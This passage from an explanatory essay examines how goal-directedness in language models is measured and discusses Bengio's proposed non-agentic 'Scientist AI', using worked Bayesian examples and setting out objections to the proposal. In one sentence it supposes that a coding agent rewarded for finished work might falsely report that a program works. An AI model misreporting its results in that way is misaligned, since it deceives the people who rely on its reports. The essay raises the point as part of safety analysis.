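0.9 × log2(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

A system that always picked the rewarded door would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

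This works well for comparing behaviour, but a base model can get a high score for a goal that comes from the text. A model continuing the record of a strong chess player's game would score highly for the goal of winning, and the same model would score highly for losing if the player in the record were trying to lose. A better test of whether the model itself has a goal would be to change the text in ways that don't bear on the goal and see whether the model still pursues it.

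In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model uses its abilities when pursuing a goal that someone gives it. They tested each model on parts of a task, such as measuring blocks and planning how to stack them, and estimated how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Then they compared this estimate with its actual score. If random choices would earn 20 points, full use of its abilities would earn 80 and the model earns 65, it has gained 45 of the 60 points it could have gained over random choices, or 75%. Most models fell short of full use, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

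Both methods measure how well behaviour fits a goal, but neither shows whose goal it is. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but gets its objectives from the people who design and use it. This is a sensible description of most current agents, though a goal that came from outside may still be the system's own, as hunger is an animal's.

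Goals can also make descriptions worse. A coding agent rewarded for finished work has a reason to report that a program works when it doesn't. An observer with nothing to gain would at least lack that reason to mislead anyone.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, wants to build such an observer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to bring anything about. It would have two parts, one that comes up with theories to explain the data and one that uses them to answer questions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to pursue the idea.

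The system would keep many theories in play. It would weigh them by the same rule that links Zheng and colleagues' speakers and listeners, multiplying each theory's prior probability by the probability of the data if the theory is true. To answer a question, it would average the theories' answers, giving more weight to the more probable theories. It would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and not simply as a fact. Suppose the data include a message saying that it rained at the farm last night, and rain and no rain were equally likely beforehand. Someone would send the message with a probability of 0.8 if it had rained, and of 0.1, by mistake or as a joke, if it hadn't. After the message, the probability of rain is 0.4 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.89. Then a sensor reports dry ground, which has a probability of 0.05 if it rained and 0.9 if it didn't. The products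 are now

rain: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02
no rain: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045

and the probability of rain falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.065, or about 0.31. A base model that predicts what people write might go on repeating that it rained.

The Scientist AI proposal assumes that understanding and truthful description don't need agency. In effect, Bengio and colleagues want to build the rooted being and teach it science. A 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues gives the assumption some support. It shows that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. It doesn't show that a system must be an agent to have such a model, which an opponent of Scientist AI would need to show.

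The most relevant objection comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2016 that a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations will outperform one that doesn't. A system could meet part of this objection by ranking possible experiments by how much it would learn from them, and leaving people to carry them out. But if it would have ranked another experiment first had that one been more informative, its behaviour begins to look like goal-directed control in Fulda's sense, with reducing uncertainty as the goal. A machine scientist that chose what to investigate might therefore have a little agency. The rooted being avoids this problem because it never chooses what to investigate, but it also learns more slowly.

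Another objection is that someone could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to produce some result and having a program carry it out. This is a serious safety worry, and Bengio and colleagues propose using their system to block dangerous actions by other AI agents. But the objection doesn't count against the assumption about understanding, because if adding a goal is enough to make the system an agent, it must already have understood what the actions would do.

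A third worry is that some predictions make themselves true. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, which then makes the bank fail. A system that learned from such successes could come to favour forecasts that change the world over forecasts that only describe it. Stuart Armstrong's earlier proposal for an "oracle" AI avoids this by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. The problem hardly arises for weather forecasts, because they don't affect the weather.

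The 2025 paper sets out a plan and doesn't report a working Scientist AI. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, supports part of the plan mathematically. It shows how a system that weighs theories in this way could calculate an upper limit on the probability that an action will do harm, by relying on the more pessimistic of the theories that remain plausible. The result holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. A system with no theory that mentions sprinklers could weigh its evidence perfectly and still attribute every wet path to rain.
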